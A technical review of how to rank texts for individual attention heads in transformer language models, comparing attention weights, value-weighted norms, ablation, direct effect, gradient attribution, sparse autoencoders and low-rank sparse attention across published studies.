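Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues introduced norm-based analysis of attention in *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020). They replaced attention weights with value-weighted attention, measured after the output matrix and with the value bias included. They ran BERT-base on the 992 Wikipedia sequences that Clark and colleagues had used. The sequences were pairs of consecutive paragraphs, with an average length of 122 tokens.

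Value weighting changes the order of a head's token pairs only if the vectors differ in length, so Kobayashi and colleagues first measured how much the lengths vary. For each head, they divided the standard deviation of the transformed value vectors' norms by their mean. This ratio averaged 0.22 over all heads, so a typical vector was between 0.78 and 1.22 times as long as its head's mean. The ratio was 0.12 in the most uniform head, while the norms in the most variable head ranged from 0.96 to 12.66.

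That spread is modest for an average head. Attention weights within a text can easily differ by a factor of a hundred, so among ordinary words they will usually determine which contribution is largest. Value weighting will mostly matter when the attention weights are close.

Special tokens and punctuation, however, received very large attention weights but generally contributed little to the head outputs. For the separator token, the rank correlation between attention weight and vector norm was −0.69, so pairs with more attention tended to have shorter vectors. The correlation was −0.34 for the marker that opens the text, −0.25 for commas and full stops, and −0.06 for all other tokens. These results support the suggestion by Clark and colleagues that BERT's heads attend to the separator when they have nothing to collect.

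The correlation of −0.69 covers 34,886,592 pairs, about the number given by two separators per sequence, every query token and all 144 heads. The figure therefore pools the heads, and it doesn't show that, within one head, the separator's vector gets shorter on texts where the separator receives more attention. Heads that often attend to the separator may instead have a short vector for it on every text. Either way, value weighting lowers the rank of pairs in which a separator receives high attention.

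Rarer words also had longer vectors. When Kobayashi and colleagues averaged each token's norm over all heads, the rank correlation between rarity and norm was 0.75. It fell only to 0.69 when they left out special tokens, full stops and commas. The corresponding correlations for attention weights were 0.06 and 0.28.

Ranking pairs by value-weighted attention is therefore likely to put rare words among the top key tokens. This may reflect something real, since rare words tend to carry more information. But if every top text for a head contains the name of a chemical, the head might respond only to chemicals, or it might respond to nouns of every kind and happen to have the longest vectors for chemical names. Reading texts from the middle of the ranking would help distinguish these possibilities.

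### An alignment test with known answers

Kobayashi and colleagues also tested norms on a task with known answers. They trained a German-to-English translation model and used its attention to guess which German word corresponded to each English word. One method chose the German word with the largest attention weight, and the other chose the word whose contribution had the largest norm. They scored the guesses against reference alignments using the alignment error rate, where lower is better, and averaged the scores over five training runs.

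They scored each method in two ways, because the model could reasonably attend to either of two German words at any moment. When it has just read "a" and is about to write "student", it could attend to "ein" (a) or to "Schüler" (student). Early layers tended to attend to the German for the word just read, and later layers to the German for the word about to be written.

| Method | Error rate, word just read | Error rate, word about to be written |
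|---|---|---|
| Weights, average over layers | 68.5 | 68.4 |
| Norms, average over layers | 60.4 | 62.9 |
| Weights, best layer | 29.8 | 47.7 |
| Norms, best layer | 25.0 | 41.4 |
| Norms, layer with the largest average norm | 25.0 | 83.0 |
| Norms, head with the largest average norm | 35.5 | 87.1 |

Norms did better than weights in every like-for-like comparison, by about 5 to 8 points. According to Kobayashi and colleagues, this was mainly because tokens such as the end-of-sentence symbol drew heavy attention but had short vectors, a pattern they had already found in BERT. The best result from norms, 25.0, falls between those of two dedicated alignment programs, fast_align (28.4) and GIZA++ (21.0).

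The last two rows show that a layer with large norms isn't necessarily important for a particular task. The layer with the largest average norm was excellent at aligning the word just read but almost useless for aligning the word about to be written, even though its norms were the same in both columns. A researcher who used norm size to find the part of the model that selects the next word would have chosen the wrong layer.

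One of the five training runs raised the average error rate to 35.5. In that run, the head with the largest average norm had an error rate of 77.5, compared with 23.6 to 25.7 in the other four.

### Deleting the heads that write least

Sandoval-Segura and colleagues tested the claim about small outputs directly, by deleting heads and checking whether the model got worse. The later version of their study has 12 scores in its main text and a thirteenth in an appendix. Six of the 12 are basic:

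- the average attention to the first token
- the average attention entropy
- the norm of the first token's value vector
- the average norm of all value vectors
- the output norm at the last token
- the average output norm over all tokens

The other six divide each of these by its average over the heads in the same layer. Comparing heads requires a correction like this, because a value norm of 1.0 in Llama-3.2-3B can be the largest in the first layer and the smallest in the last.

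They used 14 models from the Llama 3, OLMo-2 and Qwen2.5 families, with roughly 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. The main benchmark was MMLU, a set of 14,042 exam questions with four possible answers each. On every question, they scored all the heads, set the outputs of those beyond a threshold to zero, and recorded the model's answer, so the removed heads could differ from question to question. They tried thresholds that removed up to about 30% of the heads and also removed heads at random for comparison.

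The average output norm, divided by the layer's average, was the best score for 8 of the 14 models and among the top three for 13. Using each model's best score, excluding first-token attention, allowed 12.18% of the heads to be deleted on average while keeping accuracy within 1% of the baseline. First-token attention allowed only 4.61%. The 12.18% figure includes results from other scores, such as the average norm of the value vectors, for models where they did better than output norm.

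They repeated the experiment on PIQA, which tests common sense about physical objects, and WinoGrande, which tests what a pronoun refers to.

| Benchmark | Heads deleted, best score other than first-token attention | Heads deleted, first-token attention | Models for which relative average output norm was best |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 12.18% | 4.61% | 8 of 14 |
| PIQA | 21.38% | 10.01% | 5 of 14 |
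| WinoGrande | 14.45% | 6.90% | 7 of 14 |

A good part of the gap on MMLU comes from OLMo-2. Four of the 14 models are versions of the same OLMo-2 model at different stages of training, and first-token attention allowed deletions of only 0.42% to 2.14% on them. These models tend to use an additional sink later in the text, which a first-token score doesn't measure. For the other ten models, the averages are 10.3% and 5.9%, a smaller gap, and first-token attention was the best score for three of them.

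The different scores also identified different heads as idle. In one test on Llama-3.1-8B, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues set each score's threshold so that about 10% of heads counted as idle. Fewer than one in five of the heads that were idle by average output norm were also idle by first-token attention. A head can evidently write little without attending mostly to the first token.

Thresholds for output norm also varied less across kinds of text. Classifying 15% of the heads in one OLMo-2 model as idle required a first-token attention threshold of 0.077 on MMLU, 0.265 on PIQA and 0.109 on WinoGrande. For relative output norm, the thresholds were 0.457, 0.435 and 0.473. This is useful for a dataset that mixes long and short texts, because a cut-off on first-token attention would treat them differently.

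The scores in these experiments compare heads with one another on the same text, and none of the experiments ranks texts for one head. The deletions test only the low end of the scale. The experiments support discarding a text on which the head's output is a small fraction of neighbouring heads' outputs, but they don't test whether a head matters more on a text where its output norm is 5 than on one where it is 3.

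The success of averaging over tokens shouldn't carry over to lists of top texts either. The MMLU prompts in this experiment were typically about 3,000 tokens long, so a head that writes a long vector at only one token would have a low average norm. The procedure would delete that head, perhaps without harming accuracy on exam questions. The maximum is the safer choice for finding that one token, as it was for the 100-token texts earlier.

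Sandoval-Segura and colleagues describe an earlier study in which Guo and colleagues deleted three heads of Llama-2-7B one at a time. The effect on the model's prediction error could depend on whether the text came from Wikipedia or GitHub. Deleting a head that was dormant on Wikipedia text did not change the error on that text. Ranking texts by output norm relies on such differences between texts, but the study tested only three heads and identified dormant ones by their attention weights rather than their output norms.

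### Value-weighted attention in Chinchilla

Lieberum and colleagues used value-weighted attention for a narrower purpose, on Chinchilla, a far larger model than BERT. They wanted to know how the model produces the letter of the correct answer to a multiple-choice question once it has identified that answer. They first selected 32 of its 5,120 heads by their direct effect on the score of the correct letter. They then multiplied those heads' attention weights by the norms of the value vectors to see where in the question each head got its information.

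The heads fell into four rough groups. Some attended from the last token to the correct letter, some attended about equally to all four letters, and some mostly attended to one fixed letter whatever the answer was. The rest, late in the network, seemed to gather and amplify information from the last few tokens. Lieberum and colleagues stress that the boundaries between the groups aren't sharp.

The heads probably look up the letter of an answer that the model has already identified. They attended to the letters themselves, and in this kind of model a letter can't receive information from the answer text that comes after it. The patterns also ruled out another plausible mechanism, in which the model copies each letter to the text of its answer, then searches for the right text and reads off the letter.

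Value weighting worked well here because another measure had already shown that the heads mattered. Lieberum and colleagues didn't use value weighting to rank texts. Every text in their experiment was a multiple-choice question, so the results can't show what else the heads do.

### OpenAI's top examples for heads

In 2024, OpenAI's Superalignment team released Transformer Debugger, a tool for investigating why a small language model behaves as it does on a particular prompt, such as why a head attended to a certain token. OpenAI has also published top-ranked examples for attention heads. The tool's README, reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' catalogue entry *openai/transformer-debugger*, lists "top-activating dataset examples" for neurons, attention heads and autoencoder latents, which are features found by a trained decomposition. The README doesn't state which score ranked the examples for heads.

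The tool's code contains several measures that could be used to rank texts. The file *neuron_explainer/activations/derived_scalars/attention.py* defines a "write norm" for each pair of tokens, which is value-weighted attention measured after the output matrix. It also defines the norm of the summed output at each query token, and provides raw attention weights and gradient-based scores.

The data format file includes a function that flattens a triangular grid of pair scores into a list, to fit the format used for neurons. This suggests that OpenAI ranked pairs of tokens for its published examples, which would rule out the norm of the summed output. But the write norm, the raw weights and the gradient-based scores all exist in this flattened form, so the format doesn't show which score OpenAI used.

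Anyone who relies on the lists needs to know which score produced the ranking. If it was the raw attention weight, sinks could fill the top places. If it was the write norm, sinks would mostly drop out, but a text like text C could rank high even though its largest contributions cancel. Recomputing each candidate score on the published examples could show which one was used, because that score should decrease steadily down the list.

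Transformer Debugger also displays automatically generated explanations of what makes each component respond most strongly. For heads, these explanations describe a relation between tokens. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the insides of language models, has a page titled *oai_attention-head* that offers OpenAI's explainer for attention heads and shows recent results. One result is "attends to the token 'iPhone' from the token 'Android'".

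The examples on that page are poor evidence about heads, because their labels indicate that they describe features in the residual stream of Google's Gemma 2B. Another explanation describes attention from the start of the sequence to the word "capital". Taken literally, this is impossible in Gemma, because the first token can attend only to itself.

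## Ranking texts by the head's effect on the prediction

Output norm ignores the direction of the head's output. Direction affects the prediction because a language model scores each candidate next token by taking the dot product of its final running state with a fixed vector for that token. In the three-text example, the head outputs (0.094, 0.02) on text A, (1.66, 0.05) on text B and (0.025, 1.00) on text C. If the correct next token's vector is (0, 1), the head adds 0.02, 0.05 and 1.00 to that token's score. Text B has the longest output, but nearly all of it is at right angles to the correct token's vector, so text C ranks first with a contribution 20 times as large as text B's.

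Researchers read a head's top texts to guess the head's function, but a long output vector or a sharp attention pattern is only indirect evidence of it. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) argues that only an intervention can establish which components drive a computation. Maka, Semerci and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence for this in *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation*. They studied language models that need earlier sentences to translate a word correctly, and found that a head's average attention to the helpful words didn't necessarily relate to the model's performance.

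### Direct effect, ablation and gradients

The cheapest measure of consequences is the direct effect, which is what a head's output adds to the correct next token's score without passing through later layers. Researchers call this score the token's logit. The definition used by Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, amounts to

DEᵢ = (w − w̄) · hᵢ / Sᵢ

Here hᵢ is the head output at query token i, w is the fixed vector of the correct next token, and w̄ is the average of these vectors over the vocabulary. Subtracting w̄ removes changes that raise every logit equally, since they leave the probabilities as they were. Sᵢ is the number by which the final normalisation divides the running state. It depends on everything the model has written at that token, so Rushing and Nanda keep it at its value from the original run. The normalisation's other steps are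 linear and can go into w. (The example above sets S to 1 and w̄ to zero.)

Ablation also captures the head's effects through later layers. The researcher replaces the head's output, finishes the run and records how much the loss rises. The loss at a token is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave the correct next token. The replacement can be zero, the head's average output over the dataset, or its output on another text, which is called resampling. Zero ablation also removes any constant vector that the head adds on every text, and the damage from losing it can hide the differences between texts. Using the average preserves that vector. Resampling uses an output that the head actually produces, but a single random replacement adds noise to the ranking.

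The third option, attribution patching, uses a gradient to estimate the result of an ablation. If M is the loss and δ is the replacement output minus the original one, then

M(h + δ) − M(h) ≈ ∇M · δ

One backward pass gives this gradient for every head at every token.

These scores can assign the head's effect to different tokens. Direct effect is measured at a single token, where the head writes and the model predicts. Ablating a head over a whole text may raise the loss at the fiftieth token by removing what the head wrote at the tenth, so the attention pattern at the fiftieth may show nothing of interest. The gradient of the text's total loss scores the token where the head wrote and includes the effect on all later predictions.

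### The cost of scoring every head

The table gives the number of runs per text for one head and for all 144 heads of GPT-2 small. It excludes the one extra pass over the dataset needed to compute the averages for mean ablation.

| Score | One head | All 144 heads |
|---|---|---|
| Direct effect | 1 forward | 1 forward |
| Zero or mean ablation | 2 forward | 145 forward |
| Resampled ablation | 3 forward | 146 forward |
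| Gradient estimate of resampled ablation | 2 forward, 1 backward | 2 forward, 1 backward |

*Beyond Patching* (2026) reports that the gradient estimate takes two forward passes and one backward pass, however many connections in the model one scores. A backward pass takes roughly twice the computation of a forward pass, so the estimate takes about as much computation as four forward passes. Exact ablation of a single head therefore takes less computation, and it is also more accurate.

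Ranking 100,000 texts for every head takes 100,000 forward passes by direct effect and 14.5 million by zero ablation. On Chinchilla, which has 5,120 heads, ablation would take more than 500 million. Starting each altered run at the head's own layer saves only about half of this computation.

A sensible compromise is to screen the dataset with a score that takes little compute, then ablate each head only on its highest-scoring texts. Ablating 144 heads on 500 texts each adds 72,000 altered runs. Maka and colleagues searched for important heads in a similar way. They used gradients to pick promising combinations of a head and a pair of words and intervened only on those, which cut the computation by more than 96%. However, later steps can't recover a text that the screen missed.

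### Errors in the gradient estimate

The gradient describes the effect of a small change to the head's output, but ablation makes a large change, so the estimate can be wrong. In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) compared the estimate with exact replacement across 14 combinations of model and task. For the five components with the largest true effects, they measured the average error as a share of the range of true effects. It was 18% for GPT-2 on predicting a recipient's name, 7% for Gemma 2 2B on a number-comparison task, and 69% for Pythia-410M on factual recall. One GPT-2 head that detects repeated words ranked 7th by true effect but 27th by the estimate, which was too low by a factor of 4.4.

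The gradient estimate can still give a usable overall ranking of heads. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) found that it largely agreed with exact patching on the top heads. Neither comparison involved ranking texts for a single head, though. If the estimate were 4.4 times too low on every text, the order of the texts would stay the same, but an error that varies from text to text could change it.

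Such errors can occur when a later head puts nearly all its attention on one token. Suppose this head gives 0.99 of its attention to one of two tokens, and that ablating an earlier head would lower that token's match score by 10. The gradient predicts that the attention weight will fall by 0.99 × 0.01 × 10, or about 0.10, but it would fall by 0.99, to almost nothing. *AtP* (2024) reports many missed effects of this kind, especially for queries and keys, and describes a correction for those two that takes less compute than two forward passes. Because the softmax is nearly flat at such weights, the problem should affect estimates for any head that works by redirecting a later head's attention.

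Zhang and Wang offer a more general correction, which adds a term for the curvature of the loss. Its five-step version reduced the error on GPT-2 from 18% to 3%. But even the one-step version takes two backward passes per head and prompt. Exact ablation takes only one forward pass, so someone ranking texts for a single head might as well use it.

### Helpful and harmful effects

Effects on the prediction have a sign, unlike norms and attention weights. Suppose that the correct token's vector on text B were (−1, 0) instead of (0, 1). The direct effect would be −1.66, the largest of the three in size, and the head would be pushing the model away from the right answer. Sorting by absolute value would put this text at the top, next to texts where the head helps, and a reader would have trouble seeing what they have in common. It is better to keep two lists, one from each end of the ranking. (For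 ablation, a rise in loss means that the head was helping.)

A head can harm the prediction without malfunctioning. For example, a head that raises the logit of a word from earlier in the text will do harm whenever the writer chose a new word, and those texts may show what the head does just as well as the ones where it helps. A head can also help by lowering the logit of a wrong word, as copy-suppression heads do, and this hardly affects the correct token's logit.

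### A head that matters for code

*Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (Guo, Pai and colleagues, 2024) gives the clearest evidence that a head's effect depends on the text. The main example in its Llama-2-7B experiment, mentioned earlier, was head 25 in layer 16, counting both from 0. Zeroing this head barely changed the loss on Wikipedia text, where it attends mostly to the first token, but made predictions much worse on GitHub code. The paper plots the changes without stating values, so the direction of the difference is clearer than its size.

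They chose this head because its behaviour was easy to interpret. They also show two other heads from the same layer. Head 28 has the opposite preference, being more active on Wikipedia. Head 20 is active on some inputs and idle on others, but shows no difference between the two sources. Ranking individual texts might reveal what activates head 20, where comparing broad categories of text would not.

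Guo and colleagues also ran a test on a task they had designed, so they knew the right answer. They trained a one-layer model on random character sequences in which most characters depended only on the one before. After any of three trigger characters ("t", "e" and the space), the next character was instead a copy of the one before the trigger. When they zeroed the model's only head, the model's predictions after a trigger became worse than random guessing, while its other predictions were unaffected. Ranking tokens by the change in loss would therefore have put the triggers at the top. A one-layer model is an easy case because no later head can compensate for the zeroed one.

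The later deletion experiments by Sandoval-Segura and colleagues used benchmark questions, so they don't test the contrast between code and prose.

### Choosing a target other than the correct token

Direct effect depends on how the text continues. If a head raises the logit of "Mary" but the writer chose "her", the head's direct effect is small even though "Mary" was a reasonable prediction. One can avoid this by fixing a target vector in advance and measuring how far the head's output points towards it on each text.

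Neo, Cohen and Barez used neurons as targets in *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024). They looked in the last layers of GPT-2 and Pythia models for next-token neurons, whose output vector closely matches the vector of one token. For each neuron, they ran 10,000 prompts from The Pile, a large mixed dataset, and kept the 20 with the highest activation. They cut words from the start of each of these prompts as long as the neuron kept at least 80% of its activation. They then scored every head by the dot product of its output with the neuron's input vector, and counted a head as active on a prompt if its score was more than two standard deviations above the average across heads.

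Next, they selected heads that were active on 25% to 75% of a neuron's prompts and asked GPT-4 to explain how the prompts that activated the head differed from the rest. One head activated the "as" neuron after "as early" and "as high" but not after "such" or "so long". Two heads activated the "number" neuron, one in rankings such as "number one" and the other in phrases such as "passport number".

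To test the explanations, Neo and colleagues had GPT-4 use them to classify 10 new prompts as active or inactive. Their score averages the share of its "active" answers that were right and the share of its "inactive" answers that were right, so random guessing would score about 0.5. The average for GPT-2 Large was 0.575, which means that most explanations had very little predictive value and the good examples are well above the typical explanation. GPT-4 did especially badly with heads that respond to repeated phrases, because each prompt repeats a different phrase and there is no shared wording to find.

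Neo and colleagues also zeroed the heads. The probability of the neuron's token fell more on active prompts than on inactive ones, and the difference was statistically significant in all three GPT-2 sizes they tested. The drops were small, which the researchers suggest could be because other heads do the same job.

This procedure sorts a neuron's top prompts by whether a head was active, so it never finds texts on which the head does something unrelated to that neuron. One could also use the dot product to rank a whole dataset for one head, after correcting for the size of the running state, as one must with output norms.

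In *From Concepts to Components*, Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2025) let the target be any concept they can represent as a vector, such as the French language. They run the model on texts that express the concept, compute the cosine similarity between each head's output and the concept vector, and average it over the texts. This takes one forward pass per text. In a Gemma 2 2B model, they selected the five highest-scoring heads for French and reversed the sign of their outputs. The share of French answers to 3,188 French questions fell from 85.35% to 1.66%, which is strong evidence that the selected heads matter for the choice of language.

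Su and colleagues rank heads for a concept by cosine similarity, averaged over texts. Without the averaging, the method would give each text its own score for a given head, but cosine similarity ignores the length of the head's output vector. For example, with (0, 1) as the target, text A has a cosine of 0.21 and text B only 0.03, although the head's output is close to zero on A and goes further towards the target on B. A ranking of texts should use the dot product, or at least exclude texts with a very small output norm.

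### Compensation after ablation

Direct effect misses heads that work only by changing what later heads do. Ablation detects these heads, but later components may make up for part of the loss. Rushing and Nanda call this self-repair and measure it as the part of a head's lost direct effect that doesn't show up in the final logit. If a head adds 0.5 to the correct logit and removing it lowers that logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3.

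Researchers resampled individual heads in models from several families, using 1 million tokens of The Pile for the smaller models. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair on the 2% of tokens where their direct effect was highest, which a ranking by direct effect would select. The fraction of the effect that self-repair removed varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes the model did better without the head. If that fraction were constant, ranking by direct effect and ranking by the change in the logit would put the tokens in the same order. For some heads in Pythia-410M, the two scores had no clear correlation, so they would produce quite different lists.

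Part of this repair comes from the final normalisation. Removing a head's output usually shortens the running state, so the normalisation divides it by a smaller number and everything that remains gets larger. If r is the old divisor over the new one, and the replacement output has no direct effect of its own, the correct logit changes by

(r − 1) × logit − r × DE

With a logit of 15, a direct effect of 0.5 and r = 1.02, the logit falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5. At r = 1.05 it rises by about 0.23, so the head would seem harmful on a text where it helped. Rushing and Nanda saw such reversals when they zeroed a last-layer head in Pythia-160M. They recommend either holding the normalisation fixed or avoiding zero ablation. They roughly estimate that normalisation makes up for about 30% of a head's direct effect.

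Other heads can also take over when a head is removed. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) removed the heads that copy the recipient's name in GPT-2 small and looked for their backups. Its method separated known backups from other heads with an AUC of 0.941, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The AUC rose to 0.983 with the normalisation divisor frozen, so the rescaling didn't explain why these heads appeared to respond.

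For a head with good backups, the texts with the largest rise in loss may be those where the backups failed. These texts would show what only this head can do, which may differ from what it usually does. Comparing them with the top texts by direct effect would help to detect such a difference.

### Tokens that dominate the loss

Ranking by change in loss also favours tokens that the model predicts badly. The table shows this for a head whose removal lowers the correct token's logit by 1 and leaves the other logits unchanged.

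| Probability with the head | Probability without it | Rise in loss (nats) | Fall in probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.0004 | 1.00 | 0.0006 |
| 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.62 | 0.23 |
| 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

The head does the same thing in each row, but the rise in loss is about 60 times larger in the first than in the last. A ranking by loss can therefore fill up with misspellings, serial numbers and rare surnames that the model was nearly certain to get wrong with or without the head. Averaging over a text doesn't solve this, because in a text of 100 tokens, a rise of 6 nats at one serial number raises the average more than a rise of 0.05 nats at every token.

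Ranking by the fall in probability favours tokens the model is uncertain about, which is often where a head's contribution is easiest to understand. Another option is to ignore tokens the model gives less than, say, 1% probability. That would also discard cases where a head raised the probability of the correct token but the rest of the model outweighed its effect.

Maka and colleagues found another reason to doubt the plain loss. They used gradients to predict which heads would improve a translation model if they attended more to a helpful word, then checked the predictions by intervening. They scored the predictions by average precision, which is 1 when all the right heads are ranked first. The plain loss on the correct word scored below 0.04 in six of seven tests. Comparing the correct word's log-probability with that of the best wrong alternative scored between 0.31 and 0.63 across all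 seven. Their best measure, which used probabilities instead of log-probabilities and ignored cases where the correct word was already well ahead, scored between 0.45 and 0.68.

The difference in log-probability between two tokens equals the difference in their logits, so a researcher can measure a head's direct effect on this difference without extra computation by projecting the head's output onto the difference between the two tokens' unembedding vectors. Translation tests provide an incorrect token for the comparison. In ordinary text, a researcher could use the model's most likely incorrect token, although that token would vary from one text to the next.

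## Ranking texts for one feature of a head at a time

Each score so far gives one number for everything a head does at a token, even if the head has several unrelated behaviours. Suppose a head copies digits at one token in 10,000, with an output norm of about 6, and completes web addresses at one token in 100, with a norm of about 4. In a million tokens, digit copying would fill the top 100 places. Someone reading the top 20 would not learn that the head also completes web addresses, although it does so a hundred times as often. A different formula might reverse the order, but the top places would still go to whichever behaviour it scored highest.

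Several heads can also share one behaviour, which researchers call attention superposition. Suppose one head writes (1, 1) at a token and another writes (1, −1), so later layers receive the sum, (2, 0). Neither head's output points in that direction, so a list of texts for either head would show part of the behaviour mixed with a by-product that the other head cancels.

*Progress on Attention*, by Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, provides evidence for this sharing. They trained replacements for an attention layer in an 18-layer model. Each replacement had 100,000 features, and a learned mixture of the layer's heads carried each feature from one token to another. In a second version, each feature had to use a single head. For the same reconstruction error, the single-head version usually needed two to four times as many active features, and its features more often linked tokens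 with no apparent connection. Jermyn and colleagues describe the results as preliminary, so the size of the gap may change. They also found signs that behaviours extend across layers. A set of features trained on layers 4 and 10 together needed about half as many active features as two sets trained separately.

If a head's output mixes many directions, one can look for the directions that matter and rank texts by how strongly they activate each one. Each direction has one activation per token, as a neuron does.

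### From joined heads to separate features

In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) first join the outputs of all the heads in a layer, where each head's output is its weighted sum of value vectors before the output matrix. GPT-2 small has 12 heads per layer with 64 numbers each, so the joined vector z has 768 entries. This lets a feature include contributions from several heads.

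Next, they train a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild its input from a few active features. Leaving out constants, feature k has the activation

fₖ = max(0, eₖ · z)

and the network rebuilds the input as

z ≈ Σₖ fₖ dₖ

Training adjusts the vectors eₖ and dₖ to keep the error small and most activations at zero. Features usually far outnumber the entries in z. Neuronpedia lists 49,152 features for layer 5, or 64 per entry of z.

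The third step is to work out which heads each feature belongs to. Since z is 12 heads' outputs placed end to end, dₖ also splits into 12 slices. Kissane and colleagues define the share of head m in feature k as

‖dₖₘ‖ / (‖dₖ₁‖ + … + ‖dₖ₁₂‖)

A head's share is close to 1 when the feature belongs to that head alone, and 0.083 when the feature is spread evenly over all 12 heads. These shares are partly arbitrary, like other norms measured before the output matrix. Multiplying each slice by its head's part of the output matrix before measuring its length would fix this.

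The last step is to rank texts by fₖ and read the top ones. The activation also splits exactly into contributions from heads and key tokens, because before the cut-off at zero it is a sum:

eₖ · z = Σₘ Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ (eₖₘ · vⱼ)

where A and v are the attention weights and value vectors of head m. Kissane and colleagues display the key tokens that contribute most, so a reader sees both where the feature is active and which earlier words activated it.

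Someone who wants texts for one head should sort by that head's contribution to a feature rather than by the feature's total activation. Suppose head 1 contributes 2 and head 2 contributes 1.5 to a feature on one text, while on another text they contribute 0.5 and 4. The feature's activation is higher on the second text (4.5 against 3.5), but head 1 contributes less there. Sorting by head 1's contribution, eₖ₁ · z₁, puts the first text on top. This requires no extra training, since the contribution is already a term in the sum that gives the feature's activation.

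### Every head in GPT-2 small

Kissane and colleagues trained an autoencoder on each of GPT-2 small's 12 attention layers. They measured the loss recovered, which is 100% if the model predicts as well with the rebuilt vectors as with the originals, and 0% if it does no better than when the vectors are replaced with zeros. They also judged 30 randomly chosen features per layer by reading their top texts and some weaker examples.

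| Model and layer | Average features active | Loss recovered | Features judged interpretable |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, layer 0 | 3 | 99% | 97% |
| GPT-2 small, layer 4 | 15 | 88% | 97% |
| GPT-2 small, layer 8 | 20 | 76% | 60% |
| GPT-2 small, layer 11 | 8 | 89% | 63% |
| Gemma 2B, layer 6 | 90 | 75% | 66% |

On average across GPT-2 small's layers, 80% of features were interpretable. With a sample of only 30, a result of 60% is uncertain by about 18 percentage points either way. The difference between layers 4 and 8 is still too large to be chance, though it partly depends on what the readers counted as interpretable.

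They then surveyed all 144 heads by reading the ten features with the highest share for each head. Heads in layers 0 to 3 mostly had features for single tokens, word pairs and other syntax. Layers 4 to 9 had more abstract features, such as families of related verbs or phrases to do with reasoning. Layers 10 and 11 still had some complex concepts, but layer 11 mostly made grammatical adjustments and completed word pairs.

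All ten features were closely related for only 14 heads. Kissane and colleagues conclude that about 90% of the heads do at least two different things, and an ablation experiment that didn't use autoencoders confirmed two unrelated roles for one of them.

The 90% figure depends on how Kissane and colleagues chose the features. A feature with a high share belongs almost exclusively to one head, but it may rarely be active or may account for little of the head's output. If nearly all of a head's output serves one behaviour that it shares with other heads, its ten features with the highest shares could all reflect minor roles. The survey could also miss a single role that is too abstract to recognise from ten examples, as Kissane and colleagues acknowledge. The survey is therefore good evidence that multiple roles are common, but weaker evidence about how much each role contributes to a head's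 output.

### Rules instead of top texts

Someone reading a list of top texts still has to guess what the texts have in common. Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Rule-Based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, tried to derive this from the model's weights. They trained a separate autoencoder for each head in GPT-2 small, with 2,048 features per head. Each feature therefore belongs to one head, which suits a researcher ranking texts for that head, but a behaviour that several heads share is split into separate features for each head.

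They describe each of the head's output features in terms of input features, which come from an autoencoder trained on the running state before the layer. A value score measures how strongly an input feature at the key token promotes the output feature. An attention score measures how strongly an input feature at the query token makes the head attend to an input feature at the key token. For every output feature, they take the 100 key features with the highest value scores and the 100 best query features for each, then rank these 10,000 pairs to find the most important ones. They identify three kinds of rule:

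- **Skip-gram rules** activate a feature when one word follows another at any distance. One feature in the first layer is active at "then" when "If" occurred earlier.
- **Absence rules** suppress a feature when a distracting word is present. Another first-layer feature is active at "com" after "://", unless the text contains "twitter". The word "twitter" has a higher attention score than "://" (0.097 against 0.079), so it draws attention away, and its value score is slightly negative.
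- **Counting rules** depend on how often something occurs. One feature tends to have a higher activation when "games" has appeared several times.

Top-ranked texts cannot reveal absence rules, whichever score is used to rank them. The top texts for the web-address feature would all be web addresses, and a reader would reasonably conclude that it marks how they end. Texts with "twitter" score low, so the list would not show that exception. Friedman and colleagues found possible distractors for more than a quarter of features in the first layer, and for more in higher layers. Adding the distracting word to the start of matching texts lowered the activation, and each additional copy lowered it further.

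To test the skip-gram rules, they ran 50,000 sequences of 64 tokens through the model and picked 100 random features for each head. For each feature, they collected the 150 sequences that activated it most and 150 random sequences where it was inactive. (The figure of 150 comes from the appendix; the main text gives 100 of each.) They then checked whether the rules could tell the active sequences from the inactive ones.

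They report that around 100 skip-gram rules describe most features well, with worse results in higher layers. The paper plots precision and recall without stating the values. Precision is the share of the rules' predictions of activity that are correct, and recall is the share of active cases that the rules predict. A description that never predicts activity gets a precision of 1, so precision can make very short lists of rules look better than they are.

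Friedman and colleagues warn that their test favours recall over precision, because random inactive sequences rarely resemble the active ones. Suppose a feature is active at one token in 10,000, and a rule finds every case but also fires wrongly at one token in 1,000. The rule's precision would be about 99.9% in a test with equal numbers of active and inactive examples, but only about 9% in ordinary text, where there would be ten false alarms for every correct prediction. For the web-address feature, a fair test would include many Twitter links, which random sampling would seldom provide.

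### Units that each write in one direction

An autoencoder decomposes a layer's output after the heads' contributions have been combined. Low-Rank Sparse Attention, or Lorsa, replaces the layer with many small attention units, so every feature has its own attention pattern. He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, trained these units to reproduce the layer's output from its input.

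Each unit computes attention weights as an ordinary head does, but its value at each key token is a single number vⱼ. At query token i, its activation is

zᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ vⱼ

and it writes zᵢ times a fixed vector. He and colleagues scale this vector to length 1, so the activation is also the unit's output norm. The disagreement between ranking by norm and ranking by direction disappears, because a unit has only one direction. The terms of the sum show how much each key token contributed.

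In Pythia-160M, about 6,000 units replace the 12 heads of each layer, with 64 units active at each token. In Llama-3.1-8B, about 32,000 units replace 32 heads, with 128 active. He and colleagues ran the units over 100 million held-out activations and kept the 16 highest-scoring tokens for each unit. Some units respond to narrow subjects, such as Apple and its products, or years of birth and death.

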